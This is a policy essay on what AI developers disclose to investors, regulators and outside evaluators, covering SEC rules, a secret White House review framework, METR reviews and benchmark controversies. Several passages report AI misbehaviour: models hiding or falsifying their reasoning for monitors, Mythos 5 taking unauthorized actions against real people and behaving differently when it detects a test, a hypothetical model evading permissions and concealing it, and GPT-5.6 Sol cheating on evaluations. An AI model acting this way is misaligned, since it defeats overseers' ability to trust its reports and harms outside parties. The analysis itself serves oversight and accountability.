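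Anthropic made this costly public gesture 11 days after Regulation FD began to apply to it. The timing is weak evidence for the hopeful prediction, because Anthropic had also held back its Mythos-class models earlier in the year, when it was private and could brief any investor it liked.

### Mostly good news

Before Anthropic listed, researchers could study only what other companies told investors about AI. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,856 Forms 8-K that mentioned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A Form 8-K is usually due within four business days of the event it reports.

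Strauss and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, sort the filings by tone. Of those it could classify, it rated 4,952 (about two thirds) as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Most concerned business matters, such as partnerships, licensing deals and financial results, and safety rarely came up. Companies also put most of their AI news in a voluntary catch-all category, which the researchers take as a sign that companies don't know where it belongs or whether it is important enough to report.

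This fits the pessimistic prediction only loosely. Most of the companies were small and presumably used AI more than they developed it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together made only 56 of the filings, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private, made none. The study also doesn't compare these filings with filings on other subjects, and companies may use this form for good news of any kind.

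Strauss and colleagues made five proposals:

- The SEC should explain which AI events and risks are material under its existing rules.
- Form 8-K should have a separate item for material AI incidents, like the one the SEC added for cyberattacks in 2023.
- Annual reports should have a section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it and what could go wrong.
- The SEC should keep bringing cases against companies that mislead investors about AI.
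- Congress should reverse changes made in 2012 that help large companies stay private.

The fifth would have affected Anthropic most. Before the 2012 law, a company had to register once it had 500 shareholders. The law raised that limit to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income, and stopped counting employees paid in shares. A fund counts as a single shareholder even if hundreds of investors pool their money in it. Strauss and colleagues suggest counting each investor in such funds and limiting private fundraising to, for example, $1 billion over a company's lifetime. Anthropic raised about $141 billion before it had to publish a prospectus.

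The incident item would do less for safety than its name suggests. Strauss and colleagues define an incident by its effect on the business, and their examples include a model that misprices loans and an outage that interrupts a service. If Heron's developer found in a private test that Heron could help someone build a weapon, the discovery would not meet this definition because it would not yet have affected the business. But they also want companies to watch for warning signs, such as a rise in how often users get past a model's safeguards, and to consider whether each one calls for a filing.

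### When doubts become material

Five days after Anthropic's listing, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which shows how hard it is to decide what investors need to know. Sources told Axios that the two companies' strongest models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote out a false version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

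OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

A reasonable investor would probably want to know this, because a developer that can't release its best models will struggle to sell them. But Anthropic had already told its investors much of it in general terms, warning in the prospectus that capabilities might outrun safety measures, that models were becoming harder to monitor, and that people within the company feared catastrophe. Investors learned from Axios only how widespread the doubts were.

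A US company can also usually keep important information private unless a specific rule requires it to publish. It must include material facts in a prospectus when it sells shares, and cover certain subjects in its regular reports. It must not make statements that mislead because of what they omit, and under Regulation FD it must publish any material news it gives to favored investors. So the Axios report gives no reason to think that either company broke a disclosure rule.

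It is easier to judge whether a test result is material than whether a mood among the staff is. Suppose Heron's developer is worth $500 billion, of which $200 billion depends on releasing Heron. Internal tests raise the chance that it can never be released from 10% to 40%. The expected loss rises by $60 billion, or 12% of the company's value, which is very likely material. If Heron belonged to a conglomerate worth $4 trillion, the same loss would be 1.5% of the company's value, and its lawyers could argue that the result was material or that it wasn't. Anthropic's listing may therefore make more safety findings subject to securities law than Alphabet's or Meta's did, because Anthropic has little to sell except Claude.

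Opinions are harder to judge than facts. If the developer writes in its prospectus that it believes Heron is safe, must it add that some engineers disagree? The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's stated belief that its contracts were legal. It reasoned that a company needn't mention one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues had approved the practice. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts that conflict with what a reader would assume about its basis. The developer probably needn't disclose one engineer's doubts about Heron. If most of the team that tested Heron thought it unsafe, the developer would have a much weaker defense for saying only that it believed Heron was safe.

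Securities law also limits how much any danger can matter, because a shareholder can lose at most the full value of a share. A 1% chance that Heron bankrupts its developer and a 1% chance that it kills everyone therefore look the same to someone who cares only about the investment, since either outcome makes the share worthless.

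## What developers tell governments in private

US officials, unlike investors, can keep a developer's models off the market. In June 2026 they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to delay the general release of another. Developers therefore have much more to gain from reassuring officials in private than they did in 2024, when the government's testers could do little more than advise.

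### How an access agreement works

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed America's first access agreements, which let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) examine their major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

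Under such an agreement, Heron's developer would give CAISI access to the model before release, probably with some of its safeguards removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities. The specialists give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes from across government. The developer can then fix the problems they found, but NIST describes these improvements as voluntary.

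In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

In Britain, leading developers have also voluntarily let UK AISI test models before release since the government set it up in 2023, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). OpenAI said it had shown the institute nonpublic details of how its safeguards worked and had lent it versions of its models with some safeguards removed. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

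These accounts come from OpenAI and mostly describe problems it later fixed. A developer has little reason to publicize a weakness it couldn't fix.

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which restricted Anthropic's models in June. Nothing suggests that CAISI's tests led to the restrictions. But a developer deciding how much to show CAISI has to consider who else in the government might hear about it.

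### Few public results

CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations but didn't list them. NIST didn't say how many it had published or mention any duty to publish them. The American and British institutes released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and CAISI has since published critical reports on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. CAISI didn't need an access agreement for those models because anyone can download and test them.

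Outsiders can therefore read a handful of official reports, plus whatever developers choose to mention in system cards and blog posts. Most of the 40 seem to remain private. CAISI also seems to tell American companies about their weaknesses in private but to publish those of their Chinese competitors, which could make American models look safer even if every test was fair.

### A British test that produced bad news

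One confidential test did lead to damaging public evidence. In July 2026 UK AISI ran cybersecurity tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and on Mythos 5, a successor to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with internet access on and some safeguards off. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute said the actions stemmed from a few connected behaviors and weren't 19 separate incidents.

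In October the institute published a fuller investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and reported that no harm had resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make an attack less likely, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behavior had really improved.

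Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That description is far more specific than anything in its prospectus about models that might conceal their objectives. The institute also had to admit that its own controls had failed, which makes its account easier to believe.

However, the incident involved outsiders. The code-hosting site GitHub confirmed that the activity broke its rules, so the institute would have struggled to keep the matter quiet. If Heron failed a test in a sealed laboratory, no outsider would notice. The British report is therefore weak evidence of how often testers publish ordinary bad results.

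### From a warning to a secret framework

The American review system began with a warning in April, when Amodei went to Washington to talk about Mythos. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later said on a podcast that Amodei "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought this had worried everyone, but that there was "some truth to it", AsiaOne reported.

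Sacks is a critic of Anthropic, and his summary may be unfair, but it allows a rare comparison between what a developer told officials and what it told the public about the same model. Anthropic publicly warned that month that Mythos Preview's abilities could speed up attacks, so its private and public messages seem to have matched, at least on the main point.

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text. Trump told officials to do the following within 60 days:

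- create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, deciding which models are "covered frontier models";
- design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which the government can get access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners";
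- help developers choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms and disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the partners, not the public. The order doesn't limit how long partners may have exclusive access to a model or define who can be a partner.

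Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its sister model, Fable 5. Anthropic, which had unveiled both models only days before, complied by taking them offline for everyone. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the action had a factual basis.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 government-approved customers. It had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, but said it didn't want this sort of process to become "the long-term default". The same day, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Both Anthropic models were back by July 1, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

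On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light to release GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The general release followed on July 9. OpenAI had made significant changes at the government's request before the release, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), which doesn't describe the changes. If they fixed a serious flaw, customers benefited from a private conversation without learning that the flaw existed.

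Altman planned another round of briefings for late July, with officials and members of Congress. OpenAI's head of public affairs, Chris Lehane, said some of the meetings would cover the company's next family of models and how they would affect work. Officials were finishing the framework at the time. In a briefing like this, a company can both inform people about a model and lobby them about the rules for it, and outsiders can't tell how much of each took place.

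The White House finished the framework around August 1 and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies on August 4. It had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). What outsiders know comes mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready to launch, which should make the results more relevant to what customers will use but leaves less time to fix problems.

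During the review, the developer's staff would reportedly have only limited access to the model. A month of restricted use is expensive for a company that relies on its newest model to write code. But the expense would be about the same whether the model was sound or flawed, so taking part wouldn't be a useful signal unless flawed models faced longer reviews.

| Part of the review | What the public knows | What it doesn't know |
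|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with advanced cyber capabilities | The threshold, which is classified |
| Length | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | How long the partners keep it to themselves |
| Decision makers | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Who decides that a model is ready for release |
| Trusted partners | Developers and officials choose them together | The criteria and most of the names |
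| Results | What developers choose to mention | Scores, and what counts as good enough |

### Keeping models from the British

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. An unnamed official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. According to Stan, Anthropic said in its announcement that only certain US organizations could use the model and that the company was working with the government to widen access.

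The request does not seem to have led to a costly public signal. Anthropic publicly explained who could use the model, but that is hardly a substitute for letting an independent body test it.

That is weak evidence against the hopeful prediction, because Anthropic could still brief the American officials who controlled its release, and British testers had no similar power. The public may have lost more than Anthropic did, since UK AISI had revealed Mythos 5's misbehavior only seven weeks earlier. There is no evidence that the White House was trying to prevent another embarrassing report.

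### Persuading people who can say no

If officials can delay a release, a developer has good reason to put them ahead of everyone else. Suppose Heron will earn $200 million a week, and there is a 50% chance that officials will ask for a four-week delay, which would cost $800 million. A private briefing that cut that chance to 10% would be worth $320 million. A public report of the same quality might bring in $50 million of business from cautious customers. So the developer will put its best people and evidence into the briefing. Once officials are satisfied, it may decide that the public report would bring in too little to justify giving the information to competitors.

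Officials' power to delay also affects what the developer tells them. In the earlier example with two audiences, Heron's developer gained 2 by admitting a serious flaw to officials, because they could help contain it. Suppose they would now also block Heron, a loss of 3 for the developer. Admitting the flaw would then leave the developer 1 worse off, so it would deny the flaw even in private. Officials would know this and learn nothing from the denial.

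This is a good reason for officials to ask for the model as well as a meeting. They can check a model's hacking skills without trusting anyone. But they are less likely to find something that Heron's staff noticed only after months of daily use, such as the two occasions when the model got around its permissions and hid what it had done. A government that punishes developers for reporting bad news will get less of this information, which it can't easily find itself.

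The events of 2026 may have taught developers this lesson. Anthropic warned officials about Mythos in April, and by June the government had restricted Anthropic's newest models and some of Trump's allies were blaming the company for the extra scrutiny. OpenAI then introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as better at helping people find and fix security holes than at carrying out attacks. This is weak evidence at most, because the models were different and OpenAI's description of its own model may have been accurate.

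Developers also have reasons to stay honest. They will need the same officials' goodwill for the next model, and officials may react much more harshly to discovering a hidden flaw than to being told about it early. A developer that expects officials to find the flaw anyway should admit it. Good testing therefore also makes private briefings more honest, because it makes lying riskier.

If a rule banned private briefings to officials but still let them delay a release, Heron's developer would have to satisfy them in public or wait. If publishing its evidence would cost it $300 million by helping competitors, it would still publish to avoid a delay of more than a week and a half. The hopeful prediction therefore looks strongest when the recipient can block the product, because the developer then loses money by staying silent.

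But the evidence might also show attackers how to get past Heron's safeguards. Officials would have to choose between allowing Heron's release on thin public evidence and demanding details that nobody should publish. The ban could easily leave officials with less information while giving the public little more.

### "The government tested it"

A developer that has been through a review may want to tell customers so. How much this should reassure them depends on the test.

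Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that Heron is sound. If she knows that the government's test passes 95% of sound models and 20% of flawed ones, hearing that Heron passed should raise her estimate to 88%. If she doesn't know the criteria, and thinks the test is equally likely to be that one or one that passes every model, the same news should raise it to only 71%. If the developer says only that the government tested Heron, her estimate should stay close to 60%, because a developer whose model did badly could say the same thing.

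She also needs to know what the test covered. The benchmark in Trump's order measures cyber capabilities, and a model could be harmless by that standard and still help someone make a biological weapon or deceive its own users. CAISI's agreements allow broader testing, so "the government tested it" could refer to the cyber benchmark, a broader review, or both. She needs to know which version was tested too, as UK AISI's trouble with GPT-5.5 showed.

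Officials' approval of a model's release is a bit more informative, since they have shown that they will sometimes object. But they might have agreed because the developer fixed a problem, because the model was weaker than they had feared, or because they had run out of time. They might not have had a standard. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from late June, the think tank FAI argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

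The developer gains from this uncertainty, because customers are likely to imagine a stricter test than the one that took place. Just Security argues that a voluntary scheme lets the largest companies "borrow the legitimacy of the state" while keeping competitors out. The officials who ran the review can't easily correct a misleading claim about it without revealing confidential information.

### The case for confidentiality

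Some of what developers and officials tell each other should stay private for a while. Publishing the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed them would have helped attackers. Developers also have to tell officials how their safeguards work and what they plan to sell, and most would refuse if competitors could read this information.

Candor is another reason, at least for problems that officials can help with and won't punish the developer for admitting.

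A secret benchmark is also harder to cheat. If developers knew the exact questions, they could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid the extra scrutiny that covered models receive.

Semafor columnist Reed offers a different defense. Reed doubts that any government agency can certify a model as safe, and thinks the review is really meant to give the United States an early look at new cyber capabilities. The government would want to keep that knowledge to itself anyway. On this view, the public isn't missing a safety verdict, because there isn't one. That may well be right, but it is also a reason for customers not to treat the review as a safety verdict.

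### The critics' case

The critics worry most about favoritism. The Trump administration has fought Anthropic in court over the supply-chain label, and it now influences when Anthropic can release its models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it argues that under secret rules, a president could delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in, or make one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave the other out. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but the critics argue that people outside the government would have no way to tell.

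Smaller developers complain of being left out. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that few of the companies that previewed the framework were open-source developers. The framework apparently excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. That spares their makers a review, but customers might come to prefer models that seem to have the government's approval. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

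In a letter released by Senator Warner's office (2026), senators also argued that if American models face unpredictable restrictions, buyers may turn to Chinese ones that look cheaper and easier to get.

Both sides would settle much of this dispute if they separated the review's rules from its findings. The arguments for secrecy mostly concern findings, such as an unfixed flaw, and the exact content of tests. They aren't reasons to keep the public from knowing which kinds of risk the review covers, who makes the decision or how a company can appeal.

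Bank supervision shows that a government can keep what companies tell it private while making its rules public. American bank examiners keep their findings confidential, partly so that banks will be open with them, but publish the rules that banks must follow. This arrangement can still leave depositors uninformed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Officials knew about many of the bank's problems, but depositors found out only when others were already withdrawing their money.

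### Attempts to see the framework

On August 3, several senators asked the administration about its review process. They wanted an answer within 30 days and urged the White House to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law, according to MeriTalk. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create such a framework and put a civilian agency in charge of the reviews.

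Twenty-eight organizations, including the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Two Democratic senators wrote again in October, this time about the industry's influence over the framework, as Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

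According to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the Protect Democracy Project requested the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the companies taking part in August, received no answer, and sued on September 1. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

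On October 30 the government refused to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework, dated July 31, is seven pages long. That is short for a rulebook, so much of the review probably depends on officials' judgment or on other classified documents.

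Another 28 of the records are messages sent to AI developers between June 25 and September 17. They name the trusted partners that could use a covered model before its release. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists it had received for national-security purposes. It also says that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security, and that it can't release any part of the records separately. It is hard to accept that no part of the seven-page framework can be released, when the president has already published its outline in an executive order. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments by November 6.

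The main change since then concerns what the companies do rather than what the public may read. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House to adopt internal controls and independent audits, but it set no deadlines. Supporters called the commitment "morally binding", judging by the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

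On December 3 the White House published some of the steps AI companies are to take on model safety. By the end of the year, each company is to set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

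The dates make these promises easier to check, since from January 1 anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But the promises remain voluntary, and the companies haven't agreed on when the auditors must finish. Because all six companies made the same promises, outsiders can't use them to tell which company has the most confidence in its models.

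## What chosen evaluators see and may publish

AI companies already invite a few outside groups to do work that resembles the audits they have promised the White House. The best known are the nonprofit METR and Apollo Research, a company that tests whether models secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Unlike officials, these groups can't delay a release. Their influence comes mostly from what they publish, and the developer decides what they see and often what they may disclose.

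### What the developer controls

Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a closed model before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered open-weight Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

The developer also chooses which version to supply. In 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested an early version of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes ARC's warning that it could not reliably judge the dangers of the launched model without testing the final version and doing its own further training on it. By June 2026 OpenAI was giving METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual guardrails.

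Testing even the final version may not be enough. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that such testing could not have caught recent incidents, such as one involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

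The length of access also affects what evaluators see. Some outside testers have had no access before release, some have had less than a week, and others more than 20 business days. Suppose Heron hides what it has done in one long task out of 500, and an evaluator can run 100 such tasks a week. She has an 18% chance of seeing the behavior at least once in one week, and a 55% chance in four weeks.

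Evaluators disagree about whether developers should pay them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo charges clients a fair market price. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, and any other grant or investment from a company it expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in its evaluation. METR accepts no payment for its assessments and is funded mostly by donations, which it does not take from employees of frontier AI companies. METR acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models.

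Evaluators who charge a fixed fee or nothing at all are still not fully independent, because they want to be hired or invited again. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay for assessments through a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. No single developer would then control an evaluator's income, but a developer could still control the evaluator's access.

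Anthropic has published its own criteria for independence, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators have also begun to write shared standards. According to its *Careers* page, METR contributed to one called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. *Audit Cards* (2025), based on a survey of 28 earlier works, proposes that every published evaluation state who the auditor was, what they examined and how, what access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results. These details would let readers distinguish a short evaluation of a restricted model from a longer one conducted inside the company.

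### Who can change the report

OpenAI says it supports outside assessors publishing detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract determines how much power such a review gives the developer, and METR's contracts in 2026 varied a lot.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Redact nonpublic information, or leave without METR telling anyone |
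| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Block conclusions that relied on nonpublic information |
| AI research at Anthropic, August to October | Redact nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that it had |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to do more.

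METR did publish some unflattering results. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. A developer free to choose the scoring method could have published either one without falsifying anything.

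In the four-company pilot, the companies had no right to approve the public report, though they saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But METR did make concessions, which its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses. A company could withdraw silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth took part. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although officials and customers would probably find those useful.

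METR says its work depends on good relationships with developers. This raises a mild version of the SEC's worry about analysts who needed private tips. METR may be entirely honest in what it writes and still be more polite than it would be if it could get access without a developer's invitation.

Outsiders can't learn much from an evaluator's silence either. METR (2026) tells its staff not to comment on developers using nonpublic information, and warns them that even confirming a lack of access reveals information. If METR says nothing about Heron, it may have found nothing, found something it can't discuss, or never seen the model.

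### When the evaluator disagrees

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automating research. On November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

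METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so the public at least knows how much is missing.

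This was therefore verifiable disclosure for METR, but everyone else has to trust METR's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this isn't good enough, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. The November report supports the argument, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which means other experts might have read it differently.

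In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR reviewed both the original report and a revised version, and told readers to rely on its review of the original. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer could correct its mistakes after seeing a draft review and appear never to have made them.

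In March, METR (2026) had also found weak arguments in Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. The May review relied on similar evidence, which an evaluator who had to decide before release wouldn't have had.

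METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in all three of its reviews of the company's risk reports. The reviews are good evidence that a developer will tolerate public criticism of its reasoning, but a verdict that a model about to go on sale is dangerous would be a much harder test of that tolerance.

### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

Private arrangements can mislead the public even when every published number is accurate. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%.

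Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's funding only in a version of its paper that appeared that day. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to this and said that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was holding back. Epoch's contract had stopped it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the material.

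Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement, and Epoch's lead mathematician on the project thought the score was legitimate. The harm was that people took FrontierMath for an independent benchmark when OpenAI had commissioned it and, unlike its competitors, had access to most of the answers.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got a score of about 10%. This doesn't prove cheating, since OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different selection of problems, and the released model wasn't the one it had tested in December. But someone who bought access to o3 because of the December score was getting a weaker model.

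Epoch admitted it should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. It promised to inform them about industry funding and to disclose publicly who had access to the problems. OpenAI isn't known to have announced any change of its own.

### Publishing the best of many tests

Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models are ranked. The paper found that a few large developers had privately tested many variants of a model and released only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

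In the researchers' simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. In a small real test, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, and the copies ended up 17 points apart, which can only have been luck.

The same thing could happen with Heron without a leaderboard. Suppose its developer trains ten variants that would each block 90% of misuse attempts in the long run. An outside tester makes 100 attempts on each one. Chance alone will spread the scores out, and the highest will be about 94% on average. The developer releases that variant and truthfully reports its score. Heron then seems to let through about 6% of attempts, when its true rate is 10%. A competitor that tested only one equally good model would report about 90% and look worse.

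Longer tests reduce the error. With 1,000 attacks per variant, the best score would average about 91.5%. Retesting the top-scoring variant on new attacks removes the error if the developer reports only the new score.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation was flawed because variants do differ, so a developer that picks the highest scorer is often picking a better model. It also said that it publishes scores only for models that people can use, that new votes keep coming in after release, and that any developer may submit as many variants as it likes.

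Both sides are partly right. If the true share of attacks blocked by Heron's variants ranged from 80% to 95%, choosing the best would make the released model safer, and most of its high score would be deserved. But readers can't separate skill from luck unless they know how many variants the developer tried and how widely the scores varied, and LMArena's arrangement hid both.

LMArena had changed its rules earlier that month, after Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and different from the one it released. The tuned version ranked second, and the released one ranked around 32nd. After the paper appeared, LMArena refused to cap private tests or publish scores for unreleased models, but agreed to change how it chooses which models to show voters. Meta isn't known to have promised to test fewer variants.

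### Three remedies

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access for any qualified tester | Choosing a friendly evaluator | Quote the most favorable of many reports |
| Registration before results are known | Publishing only the best score | Keep outsiders away |
| A guaranteed right to publish | Blocking or softening a report | Invite a gentler evaluator |

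Open access is easiest after release, when anyone can buy an account. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that even then companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. It recommends a safe harbor, which would protect good-faith testers from legal action and account suspension. Before release, wider access gives people more chances to steal or leak the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, recommends standard access levels and shared security controls so that developers can't use security as an excuse to keep testers out.

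Registration would require the developer or evaluator to record each test, and the variants it covers, before seeing the results. Some encouraging evidence comes from a 2015 study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin of large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard for these trials, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published afterward. Other things changed in those years, but researchers who had to name their main outcome in advance could no longer choose a favorable one after seeing the results.

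AI developers test models constantly during training, so a register of every internal test would be too long to read. A narrower rule could cover outside evaluations and any result developers cite publicly. Under that rule, Heron's developer would have to say that 94% was the best of ten results, and a careful reader would then ask for another test.

A right to publish is the only one of these remedies that deals directly with bad news, and it would have let Epoch disclose its funding from the start. But it can also lead developers to choose weaker evaluators. Suppose a tough evaluator finds 80% of serious flaws and a gentle one finds 30%. A developer that can block the report may well invite the tough evaluator, fix the flaws she finds and not disclose them. If evaluators have a right to publish, the developer may prefer the gentle one, and the public would then read an honest report about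 a model with more undiscovered flaws.

Registration is probably the easiest of these to adopt, because brief entries reveal no trade secrets. A right to publish matters more for safety, but it works well only if the developer can't freely choose who gets it.

### More testing or less?

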